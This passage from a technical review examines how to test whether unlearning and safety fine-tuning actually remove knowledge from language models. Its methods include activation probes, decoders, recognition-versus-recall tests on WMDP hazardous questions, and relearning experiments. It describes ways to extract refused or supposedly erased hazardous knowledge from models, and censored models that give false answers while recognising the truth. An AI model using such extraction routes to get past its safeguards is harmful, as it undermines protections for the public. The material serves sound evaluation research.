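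Only one run on gemma-2-9b tested whether the loss was confined to the intended subject. Dingeto used RMU to remove cybersecurity knowledge, and recognition in that subject fell to 0.34, below its baseline of 0.42. Recognition also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Dingeto calls the effect clean because both of these subjects remained readable, despite the substantial losses. The Qwen and zephyr models, which other researchers had unlearned, lost too much knowledge outside the target subject to settle that question. PIR also fails on models trained to defeat it.

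### Identifying the forgotten texts

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, reach a less reassuring conclusion from a different measurement. They tested whether one can tell from a model's activations that a text belonged to the forget set, regardless of whether the model retains the text's content.

They trained two simple classifiers to recognise forget-set texts, one from the original model's activations and one from the unlearned model's. The training also penalised the classifiers for disagreeing about the same text, so that they would rely on information present in both models. Goel and colleagues call this shared information residual knowledge and estimate it as

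residual knowledge = H(Y) − ½(L₁ + L₂)

where Y is whether a text belongs to the forget set, H(Y) is the uncertainty about this before looking at the activations, and L₁ and L₂ are the average losses of the two classifiers. This differs from residual knowledge in the sense of what a model retains beyond a retrained reference, so "shared information" is a clearer name for it.

One question in the TOFU experiments was about the writing style of an invented author, Xin Lee Williams. The classifier for the original model gave a 92% probability that the question belonged to the forget set, and the classifier for the unlearned model still gave 85%. For a question about a popular book by Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the probability fell from 95% to 17%. The table gives the shared information in bits for the whole benchmark. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training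 on the retain set.

| Method | Llama (8B) | Gemma (9B) | Qwen (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

If half the texts came from the forget set and a classifier was equally confident about all of them, 0.41 bits would correspond to 86% accuracy, 0.08 bits to 67% and 0.002 bits to 53%. RMU would then leave a weak but usable signal. The bit values are lower limits, since a better classifier might find more information.

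This ranking can differ from one based on outputs. On Gemma, RMU scored worse than NPO on an output-based measure of forgetting (0.56 compared with 0.73) but left much less shared information.

The audit's exact values may be unreliable. By its definitions, the information that unlearning removed and the information that the original and unlearned models share should add up to what the original model contained, so the total cannot depend on the unlearning method. But for Llama, the total rises from 0.63 bits with gradient ascent to 0.89 with RMU. This discrepancy of 0.26 bits is large compared with the 0.33-bit difference between the two methods' values in the table.

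It is also unclear what the classifiers detect. The original model trained on both the forget set and the retain set, so both should be familiar to it, and a classifier presumably separates them by content, such as the authors' names. A retrained model also processes those names when it reads the questions, so a classifier should be able to use them there too, which makes the near-zero values for the retrained models surprising. RMU's low values are also surprising, because pushing all forget-set activations towards one fixed vector could make those texts easier to identify.

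Even at face value, the audit and PIR are compatible. An unlearned model might lose the fact that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction but still process questions about her differently from questions about other authors, which would reveal that she was in the forget set. It might also retain the fact but process questions about her no differently.

Both studies place RMU among the more thorough methods. The audit ranks it first on every model, whereas PIR finds only a small advantage over NPO, with overlapping intervals. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest prompt that produces a correct answer, and their results also suggest that RMU is more thorough. On WMDP biology questions, the median answer from zephyr-7b was 2.5 times as long as its prompt in the original model, 1.58 times after NPO and 1.25 times after RMU, so the RMU model needed the longest prompts relative to its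 answers.

### Decoders that write the answer

RMU does worse when the readout has to generate a written answer. Earlier checks of RMU used a four-way classifier, trained to predict the correct letter on half of the WMDP questions and tested on the other half (*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, 2024). Unlearning counted as successful if the classifier's test accuracy was about 25%. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a method can pass this test by disturbing the ranking of a few letters.

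They instead trained a decoder for each layer to turn its activations into text. They used some of the forget set's questions and answers for training and the rest for testing. The decoders recovered substantial information from models unlearned with several methods, including RMU, where the simpler classifiers had detected no remaining knowledge.

One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder attached to one of its later layers gave the correct year, 2005. However, the couple entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that had never read the article might also have inferred the year.

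A decoder this powerful can learn facts during its training as well as reveal facts the model kept. For Llama-2-7B, it has about 131 million adjustable weights, and its training answers may contain clues to the test answers, for instance when both concern the same invented author. Evaluators should therefore run it on a retrained reference too, as with other tests that can supply information. A decoder's failure to recover facts is not conclusive either. *Cascade* (2026) reports weak recovery by its probes but does not treat this as proof of irreversible deletion, because the result depends on the probes used.

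### Hidden knowledge without unlearning

A gap between a model's activations and its output can also exist without unlearning. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found such a gap in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all ordinary models. They gave each model about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a vehicle, and collected about 1,000 answers per question. They added the true answer if it was not among them.

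They defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. They then compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks the answers better than any output score does.

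In one example, the question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The answer probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

Across all models and question types, the probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

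Part of the gap was between recall and recognition. The researchers showed a model a candidate answer and measured the probability that it would call the answer true. This score was always better than the probability that the model would produce the answer. Some of the knowledge missing from the model's answers could therefore be found without access to its activations, by asking it to judge candidate answers.

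Unlike the output scores, the probe was trained on labelled answers from other questions, which may explain some of its lead. The added true answers could also differ in style from the wrong ones, all of which the model had written itself. Even so, if an unlearned model's activations reveal more than its answers, that gap may have existed before unlearning. An evaluator should measure the gap in the original model and the retrained reference before attributing it to the unlearning method.

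### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can detect information that doesn't affect a model's answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that this can happen at the last step, where a model converts its final activations into a score for each possible token and then into probabilities. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, adding 5 to each leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. So if a fact affects the activations only in a way that raises every score equally, a probe could read it perfectly even though it has no effect on the output.

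The proof shows that such a case is possible, but not that unlearning methods produce it. Later layers also process the information in an earlier layer, so that information may affect the answer in other ways.

Someone with access to the activations can exploit information that the model itself doesn't use. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among each model's 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Goel and colleagues report that unlearned models with more shared information were more vulnerable to attacks that restore forgotten behaviour. For Llama, shared information had a correlation of 0.60 with the success of one such attack, light fine-tuning, compared with 0.41 for a standard membership test. This suggests that the information their classifiers detect is related to what an attacker can recover, although weaker unlearning could increase both shared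 information and vulnerability.

To test whether a model uses a signal, a researcher can change the signal and see whether the answer changes. Dingeto did this by adding the recognition direction to gemma-2-9b's activations at the tokens of a wrong option. The model then chose that option 18.9% of the time. Adding random directions of matched size had this effect 0.5% of the time, and adding the direction associated with the option's letter had no effect. In another model, phi-4, adding the recognition direction led the model to choose the wrong option 12.2% of the time.

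The recognition direction can therefore influence the answer, which is more than most probing studies show. But in most trials the model did not choose the option Dingeto had marked, so other information must also affect its choice. Dingeto does not claim that the model needs this direction, and a test that removed it was inconclusive. Pushing activations in a direction shows what can affect the model's answer, which may differ from what normally does.

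The steering test used two models that had not undergone unlearning, and questions they could answer. It could also be run on an unlearned model in which PIR can still identify the correct option, as it sometimes could in zephyr-7b. If strengthening the signal at that option made the unlearned model choose it more often than the same change did in a retrained reference model, the remaining information would still be connected to the unlearned model's answers.

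## Recognition and recall after ordinary and safety fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject can lower a model's recall scores while its recognition scores hold steady, and safety fine-tuning trains a model not to state some of what it has learned. So when an unlearned model can recognise facts that it no longer states, the unlearning method isn't necessarily the cause.

### Medical training and trivia questions

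Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned three models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical questions, and tested them on other subjects. Their main recall test was TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions without options. They scored it by exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to an accepted one, and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Their recognition tests included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The table gives scores in percent before and after fine-tuning.

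| Model | TriviaQA, exact match | TriviaQA, F1 | MMLU, non-medical | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 → 44.0 | 71.0 → 56.6 | 64.8 → 65.5 | 44.2 → 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 → 23.3 | 43.1 → 31.4 | 73.3 → 73.8 | 64.8 → 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.6 → 1.0 | 39.1 → 13.6 | 66.7 → 67.5 | 58.7 → 45.9 |

Llama's exact-match score on TriviaQA fell by 21 points, while its MMLU score rose slightly. The two benchmarks cover different facts, so Chen and colleagues also tested a set of TriviaQA facts in both exact-match and multiple-choice formats. Exact match on these facts fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed.

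However, most of the lost answers had the wrong format or length, which doesn't show that the model failed to recall the fact. Chen and colleagues found this problem in 77.3% of 300 answers to questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had not. A model that gives the right name and then adds an explanation has recalled the fact, but it fails exact match. The models probably learned this habit from MedMCQA, whose training answers consist of the correct option and an explanation. The fine-tuned model also still often started its answers correctly, since on the matched facts the first token of the correct answer was its top prediction almost as often as before fine-tuning.

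If the 300 cases are typical, format accounts for about 16 of the 21 points Llama lost. Some of the other five may come from correct answers worded in a way that exact match rejects.

A prompt with four worked examples recovered 270 (90%) of the 300 answers. Only 232 of the 300 had failed because of format or length, so at least 38 of the recovered answers had failed for other reasons. These 38 are the study's best evidence that the model had kept facts it did not produce, although they may also include some correct answers whose wording was not accepted.

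Further training on text that contained none of the answers also changed the recall score. When Chen and colleagues added ordinary training on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, with TriviaQA's questions and answers removed, Llama's exact-match score fell further, to 32.9%. When they instead trained the model to match its original next-token probabilities on the same passages, the score was 51.6%. Non-medical MMLU scores stayed within a point of each other. An exact-match score can therefore change by almost 20 points for reasons largely unrelated to which facts the model has stored.

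The recognition results need a similar correction. The medical training consisted of four-option questions, so the models practised the format of the recognition tests but not that of the recall test. Fine-tuning on medical articles might have affected the two formats more evenly. Recognition also declined in some cases, with both Qwen models losing more than 12 points on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test.

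An unlearning study could control for the side effects of further training by fine-tuning a copy of the original model on unrelated text for the same number of steps. If the copy shows the same gap between recall and recognition as the unlearned model, the gap is a side effect of further training. Grading answers by meaning instead of exact match would avoid much of this problem.

### How a shared shift can hide old facts

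*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance when the model still has the knowledge. It summarises this as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge", where task alignment is roughly how well the model applies its knowledge to the task.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied how this happens in a small model trained on biographies of invented people. They split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. After the model learned both groups, the researchers trained it only on new people, whose answers all came from group B's half.

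Recall of the facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although group A never reappeared in the training data, and later declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, recall showed only a slow decline.

Their explanation is that the new training first makes every answer in group B's half more probable, whatever the question. Suppose the model scores three possible home towns for someone in group A, giving 6 to Boston (the correct answer), 4 to Denver and 3 to Leeds. Boston and Denver belong to group A's half and Leeds to group B's. If training adds 5 to every answer in group B's half, Leeds rises to 8 and the model answers "Leeds". But Boston still scores 2 points more than Denver, so the model would pass a forced choice between them.

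Two results support this account. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores across the group A facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. In a simplified network with the same pattern of forgetting, even at the lowest point of the collapse, the correct answer for most group A facts still ranked first among the answers in its own half.

The test result therefore depends heavily on the choice of foil. Using Denver would show that the model still has the fact, while using Leeds would suggest that it has lost it. Orhan found something similar when later training on news made ordinary sentences a poor foil for random words. Evaluators should avoid foils that the latest training has made more probable in general.

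The effect also occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, when Palit and colleagues trained it on new facts and tracked real-world facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall declined steadily and never recovered during training. But removing the largest single component from each weight update restored most of the old facts, so most of them were still in the model. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

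These experiments did not involve unlearning, but they suggest which methods are more likely to hide facts than to erase them. Training a model to give the same refusal to every question about a forgotten person shifts all the answers in the same direction, which could leave their ranking unchanged. NPO lowers the probability of each forgotten answer separately, so it could also change how that answer ranks against a foil. A direct test is needed to establish whether real unlearning methods differ in this way.

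### Learning, keeping and replacing invented facts

Invented facts let researchers track recall and recognition from when a model first learns them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) created 150 such facts, including that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on ten differently worded statements of each fact. One model in each family had 3 to 4 billion parameters and the other had 11 to 14 billion.

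In the recall test, the models had to name what cures the disease. In the recognition test, called verification, they had to judge whether a given substance cures it. The verification score averages accuracy on true and false candidates, so a model that always answers yes gets 50%. The training data contained only statements, so the models were not trained on either kind of question.

In every family and at both sizes, the models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. The gap between the two abilities usually closed with more training, but the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end.

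Comparing the two scores directly makes the gap look larger than it is. A model that knows a share q of the facts and guesses on the rest scores q on the recall test but 0.5 + q/2 on the verification test. If it knows 20% of the facts, it scores 20% on recall and 60% on verification. Guessing can't explain the whole gap, however, because verification was sometimes well above 50% while recall was near zero.

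The same calculation applies to a result from GPT 5.4, a commercial model. When asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When shown scores to judge, it accepted 80% of true ones and rejected 88% of false ones, an average accuracy of 84%. A model that knew half the scores and guessed on the others would average 75%, so GPT 5.4 seems to have recognised some scores that it couldn't produce. In those cases, it may have known only part of the answer, such as who won, which is enough to reject a score in which the other team wins.

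Verification also held up better than recall when Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on unrelated facts. Recall collapsed, while verification declined gradually and levelled off at a higher score. That score was higher in larger models and in models trained longer on the invented facts. Orhan likewise found that recognition of trained sentences outlasted recall, and this result extends that finding from the wording of sentences to the facts they state.

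The loss on the original training sentences rose as recall collapsed, but verification held up even as the loss kept rising. A higher loss on a forgotten text is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the fact. Comparing that loss with the loss on a foil could still be informative, since the foil's loss may rise by as much.

In the last phase, the researchers trained the models on the same statements with every answer replaced. The models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and attribute it to training that never marked the old answer as wrong.

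Some unlearning methods, including WHP+ and Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method, work by replacement. If the models respond like those in Davidson and colleagues' experiment, they will give the replacement every time, and a recall test will show complete success. But the original fact may remain, and a yes/no question could reveal it.

A model can accept both answers without contradiction, because a disease can have two cures. After successful unlearning, though, it should rate the original answer as no more plausible than the retrained reference does. An evaluator can check this by asking about a third answer that never appeared in training. If the model accepts the old answer 80% of the time but untrained answers only 20% of the time, it probably still has a trace of the old one. If it accepts untrained answers 80% of the time too, it merely tends to say yes, like the WHP+ model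 in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

A forced-choice test should offer the original answer alongside wrong answers that the model was not trained to give. It should leave out the replacement answer taught in fine-tuning, because the model may choose that answer even if it has retained the original fact.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models rejected random songs from the top ten more often than songs that had held that rank a week earlier or later. This is weaker evidence that replaced facts survive. Gemini 3 Flash made about as many errors with songs from later weeks as with songs from earlier weeks, which looks more like confusion between neighbouring weeks than memory of an outdated answer. GPT 5.4 did make more errors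 with songs from earlier weeks.

### Facts that models store but do not recall

Even before unlearning, frontier models fail to recall some of the facts they store. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without that text.

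GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning at length first. When allowed to reason, models of this type recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but no more than about 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

The definitions account for part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task or question would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. The Wikipedia text may also contain clues to the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. Still, the definitions do not explain the differences between types of fact and question.

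Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of rare facts (those from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages) and 99.5% of popular facts (those from the most visited fifth). It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Facts about private individuals in a forget set would probably be at least as rare as the rare group. The original model may already fail to recall many of them, so an evaluator should count only the recall that disappears after unlearning.

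Recall also depends on the direction of the question. If the Wikipedia text states that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reversed one asks which band played its first concert there. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer. In multiple choice this disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions.

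Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one. However, a model may be able to answer the multiple-choice version correctly using only the direct association. Oasis is named among the options, so the model can start from each band and check whether it remembers that band's first concert. On this reading, the options let the model recognise the answer and also turn a reversed question into a direct one.

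The same could happen after unlearning. Suppose a method stops the model from recalling a person's birthplace when given their name, but not from recalling the name when given the birthplace. The model would fail an open question about the birthplace, but it could answer a multiple-choice question because the options include the town. Evaluators should therefore ask open questions in both directions. If the model can name the person when given the town and some other details, a recall test can also find the remaining knowledge.

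### Refusal and multiple choice on hazardous questions

Few studies compare refusals and forced-choice accuracy on the same hazardous questions. In the most direct comparison, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B the 3,668 WMDP questions with and without the answer options. They rewrote about 830 questions that made no sense without the options, and asked each open-ended question eight or ten times to measure how often the model refused.

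Llama refused in only 10% of its responses to the open questions and Qwen in 1.3%, perhaps because WMDP leaves out the most sensitive details. Epifantsev and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy was roughly the same on questions the model had never refused as on those it had refused most of the time. The models almost never refused in multiple choice. Qwen answered 40 of 67 refused questions (60%) correctly in that format, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

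A model is therefore about as likely to recognise the answer to a question it refuses as to one it doesn't. The researchers report no significant correlation between refusals and accuracy, but this doesn't prove that there is none, especially with so few refusals from Qwen. They identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", so an evasive reply without such a phrase would count as an answer. They also compared different questions within a model, not the same model before and after safety training, so the results can't show whether the training lowered recognition on all the questions equally.

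Multiple choice also raises scores on harmless questions, so refusal may not explain every difference between the formats. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), five models scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU questions with options than on the same questions without them. A safety score from one format does not reliably predict the score from the other, even when dangerous knowledge is not involved. On questions about social bias, the models appeared safer without options, scoring 99.2% compared with 94.3% with them.

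Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a related case, political censorship, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They tested two Qwen3 models that often refuse or give false answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. When shown their own responses and asked to classify them as true or false, the models did almost as well as an uncensored model. This recognition test suggests that the models can often tell when a statement they produced is false. But the evasive or official tone of the false responses may have helped them, even without any knowledge of the events. Asking them to judge true and false statements written in the same style would separate these explanations.

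Measurements from activations also suggest that refusal training leaves some of the underlying information in place. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) report in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* that some readouts trained on a base model also work on its refusal-trained version.

### Why recognition should survive safety training

Safety fine-tuning can make a model much more likely to refuse a request without changing how it ranks the possible answers. Suppose a model initially gives the right answer to a hazardous question 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%. After training, it refuses 95% of the time, gives the right answer 3% of the time and the wrong one 2%. The right answer is still one and a half times as likely as the wrong one, so a test that compares only these two will give the same result as before. Refusing may even require some knowledge, because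 a model that knows nothing about a dangerous substance may not realise that a question about it is dangerous.

Safety training succeeds if the model reliably withholds harmful information from people who ask for it. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure this, so a high score doesn't mean that the training has failed. The score can even fall for the wrong reason, such as damage to the model's general knowledge of biology. To find out whether refusals work, a developer has to count refusals and harmful answers in realistic use. The developer can report multiple-choice accuracy separately as a measure of what the model still knows.

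If a model still recognizes the correct answers after training, that is a problem if the developer claims the training removed the knowledge. This claim would be false for the circuit-broken version of gemma-2-9b, even if it never gave a harmful answer, because the right options could still be identified from its activations. The same applies to an unlearning method that works by teaching the model to refuse.

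Recognition can also be harmful in itself when a user can list the possible answers. Anyone can list the eight common blood types, so if a model refuses to state a patient's blood type but reliably ranks the right one above the others, a user who can see the scores can still learn it. The same method wouldn't reveal a long laboratory procedure to someone who doesn't already have it, because they couldn't write it down as an option.

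No study seems to have directly compared refusal with recognition for private facts that a model learned in training. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) offers indirect evidence from models that choose among listed answers and give each one a score. Eight of the nine models tested sometimes withheld a secret. When they did, their scores for 16 candidates still identified the secret in 88% to 99.9% of cases, compared with about 6% for guessing. The secrets appear to have been in the input, so the models did not have to remember them from training. A test of private facts learned in training would have to show that the model ranks the true answer higher than a model trained without that person's data does, because a model could rank a common blood type highly without having learned the person's.

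## Relearning speed as a test for remaining knowledge

An unlearned model may rank the true answer no higher than a retrained reference model does, yet still relearn the fact in fewer training steps. Psychologists call this faster relearning "savings" and have used it to find memories that people can neither recall nor recognise.

A very small network shows how this can happen. Let its score for the true answer be a × b, where a is how strongly the network represents the association internally and b is how much that representation affects the output. Suppose an unlearned network has a = 1, a network that never learned the fact has a = 0.1, and both have b = 0, so both scores are zero. If we train both towards a score of 1, each step changes b in proportion to a. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises b to 0.1 in the unlearned network and to 0.01 in the other, so the scores become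 0.1 and 0.001.

A recognition test based on choices or losses can't show that a fact has gone from the weights, because if a model that retains the fact gives the same outputs as one that doesn't, no foil can separate them. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", reaches the same conclusion about output tests in general.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came close to producing this case in real language models. They trained one small model on English and Korean and a reference model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the reference model's next-token probabilities in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to reproduce the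 same probabilities, was about as slow as the reference model, so the advantage came from the bilingual model's old weights.

However, the outputs did not match exactly, and a match on some texts can hide large differences on others. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined unlearned models that matched a retrained model on the wordings used in unlearning. On new paraphrases of the forgotten facts, the unlearned models scored on average 2.82 nats (units of natural logarithm) below a model that never learned those facts, which means they still had the knowledge. An evaluator should therefore try new wordings before concluding that only relearning can reveal what remains.

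Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, suggest why internal representations outlast the behaviour they support. They trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that left out some of its rules. The models soon almost stopped using those rules, but could still interpret them when they appeared in the input. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training. The time needed to suppress the behaviour grew in inverse proportion to the learning rate, while the time needed to lose the representations grew with its inverse square, so at a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take ten times as long and losing the representations a hundred times as long. A short unlearning run at a low learning rate may therefore change only the behaviour. However, these models were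 simply trained on data that lacked the rules, whereas unlearning methods act on the forget set directly.

### Savings for a single fact

A model might relearn a fact quickly because it is familiar with the name, the possible answers or the type of question, even if it has kept nothing of the fact itself. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 576 invented facts, such as that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. The model learned about each fact in one of three ways, which Zhou calls histories:

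| History | What the model read about Myrorak's element | What else it read |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | It is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code |
| Control | Nothing | Myrorak's registry code, and that zoridium is the element of something else |
| Wrong | It is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code |

Zhou gave each fact a different history in each training run, until it had been used with all of them, so that easy facts could not favour one history. Zhou then trained the models on about 3,000 other facts, which made the models partly forget the original facts, and measured how fast they relearned 192 of the originals. Zhou had used the other 384 to choose the settings.

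The measure starts from p, the probability of the correct answer as a share of the total for the eight possible answers to that type of question. Its log-odds are

L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The gain after u training updates is L(u) − L(0). Zhou averaged the gains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates and defined savings as

savings = average gain (Learned) − average gain (Control)

The mean savings were 0.177 nats, and the 95% confidence interval lay above zero in each of three repetitions with different random seeds. The effect is small, since an extra 0.177 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.19, which would raise a probability from 50% to 54%.

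The Wrong history tests whether practice with the question is enough to speed up relearning. Zhou found no sign that it is, since facts with this history gained no more than Control facts (a difference of −0.002). However, the wrong answer may have interfered with relearning and hidden a benefit from practice. Learned facts gained 0.171 nats more than Wrong facts, but this difference may overstate the savings because of the same interference.

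Zhou studied partial forgetting through continued training, not unlearning. Before relearning began, there was still a gap between Learned and Control facts, with log-odds 0.38 to 0.43 nats higher for Learned facts. L compares the correct answer with seven alternatives, so it is a sensitive recognition measure, and it had already detected the trace. The experiment therefore doesn't show savings for facts that a model fails to recognise. Zhou's estimates of the savings for facts with no remaining gap were positive in every repetition, but they may rely on extrapolating beyond the data.

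Subtracting L(0) removes each history's head start, but facts with different starting points still aren't fully comparable. Before the models trained on the other facts, the same formula gave savings of −4.89 nats, because Learned facts were already near the top of the scale and had little left to gain. An evaluator who ignored this could see negative savings and miss that the knowledge was well preserved.

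In a secondary comparison, Zhou counted the updates needed for p to reach 0.9. Learned facts needed about 0.69 fewer updates than Control facts. A separate group of facts that the model had never seen needed a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates, so prior learning saved about 18% of the updates needed to learn a new fact. This percentage is less certain than the main result because it divides the difference between Learned and Control facts by the number of updates for an unrelated group, and because its confidence interval included zero in one repetition. It also does not adjust for the head start of the Learned facts, so some of the saving may reflect knowledge that a recognition test could have found.

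*Lost but not erased* (2026) found a similar advantage in speech models that had switched from one language to another. These models relearned German, their first language, in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with a third language needed to learn it. Both groups had learned an earlier language, so the control group shows, as in Zhou's experiment, that it mattered what the models had learned before. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the models' earliest layers.

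### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Zhou's relearning runs gave the model the fact being tested, so only the speed of learning, not the final answer, could show remaining knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) had earlier avoided this problem by splitting the forgotten facts into two sets, T and V. Deeb and Roger retrained the unlearned model on T and tested it on V with multiple-choice questions. If unlearning had hidden all the facts in the same way, training the model to answer T could also bring back V. The shared shift that Palit and colleagues observed would have this effect, because undoing it for some facts undoes it for the rest.

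The facts in V must be independent of those in T. If T contains the year a war ended and V asks when its armistice was signed, retraining on T will teach the answer even to a model that never knew it. The test would then supply the information it is meant to detect, which is an objection raised against some tests. Deeb and Roger therefore chose largely unrelated facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and removed overlapping questions from WMDP. They checked independence directly using random birthdays for invented names. A model that had not previously learned any of these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

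They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of that of the original model given the same retraining. This held for every method, as long as unlearning had left the model's other knowledge largely intact. RMU had lowered PIR's readings to about the baseline in two of Dingeto's models, so a low internal readout may not mean that the weights have lost the facts.

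The 88% recovery rate is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scores 80%, recovering 88% of that means scoring about 70%, and a model that only guesses would already recover 31%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores lowers the recovery rate to about 83%. The experiment also didn't include a version of Llama without the pretrained facts, so we can't tell how much retraining would have helped a model that had only general knowledge of the subject.

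Recovery was weaker for the random birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. It was still high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods, close to what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are superficial and easier to reverse. If so, unlearning may look more thorough on benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach their facts through fine-tuning, than it would be for knowledge from pretraining, though the evidence here comes from only one set of fine-tuned facts.

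To check that their procedure could find hidden facts, they built a model known to contain such facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T restored accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. The procedure could still miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the network. Failing to recover facts therefore does not prove that they are gone, though recovering them is strong evidence that they remained.

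### Other influences on relearning speed

The number of steps to recovery means little without a retrained reference that goes through the same training. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) made this comparison after giving models five of the forgotten examples again. Two methods, SSD and POUR-D, had passed the output tests, yet their models reached 90% accuracy on forgotten test data sooner than the retrained ones. Models unlearned with a third method, SCRUB, recovered within four or five epochs (passes over the data), but their accuracy on retained test data was 0%. Fast recovery is hard to interpret in a model that fails on retained data, so an evaluator should report retained accuracy along with recovery speed.

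*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also reports that relearning on text that resembles the forget set in sentence structure leads to more recovery than relearning on text about the same topic. Some of the recovery may therefore come from practicing a form of answer that unlearning had suppressed. Deeb and Roger's use of independent facts doesn't rule this out, because T and V share a format. However, this kind of practice can restore an independent fact only if the model still has it.

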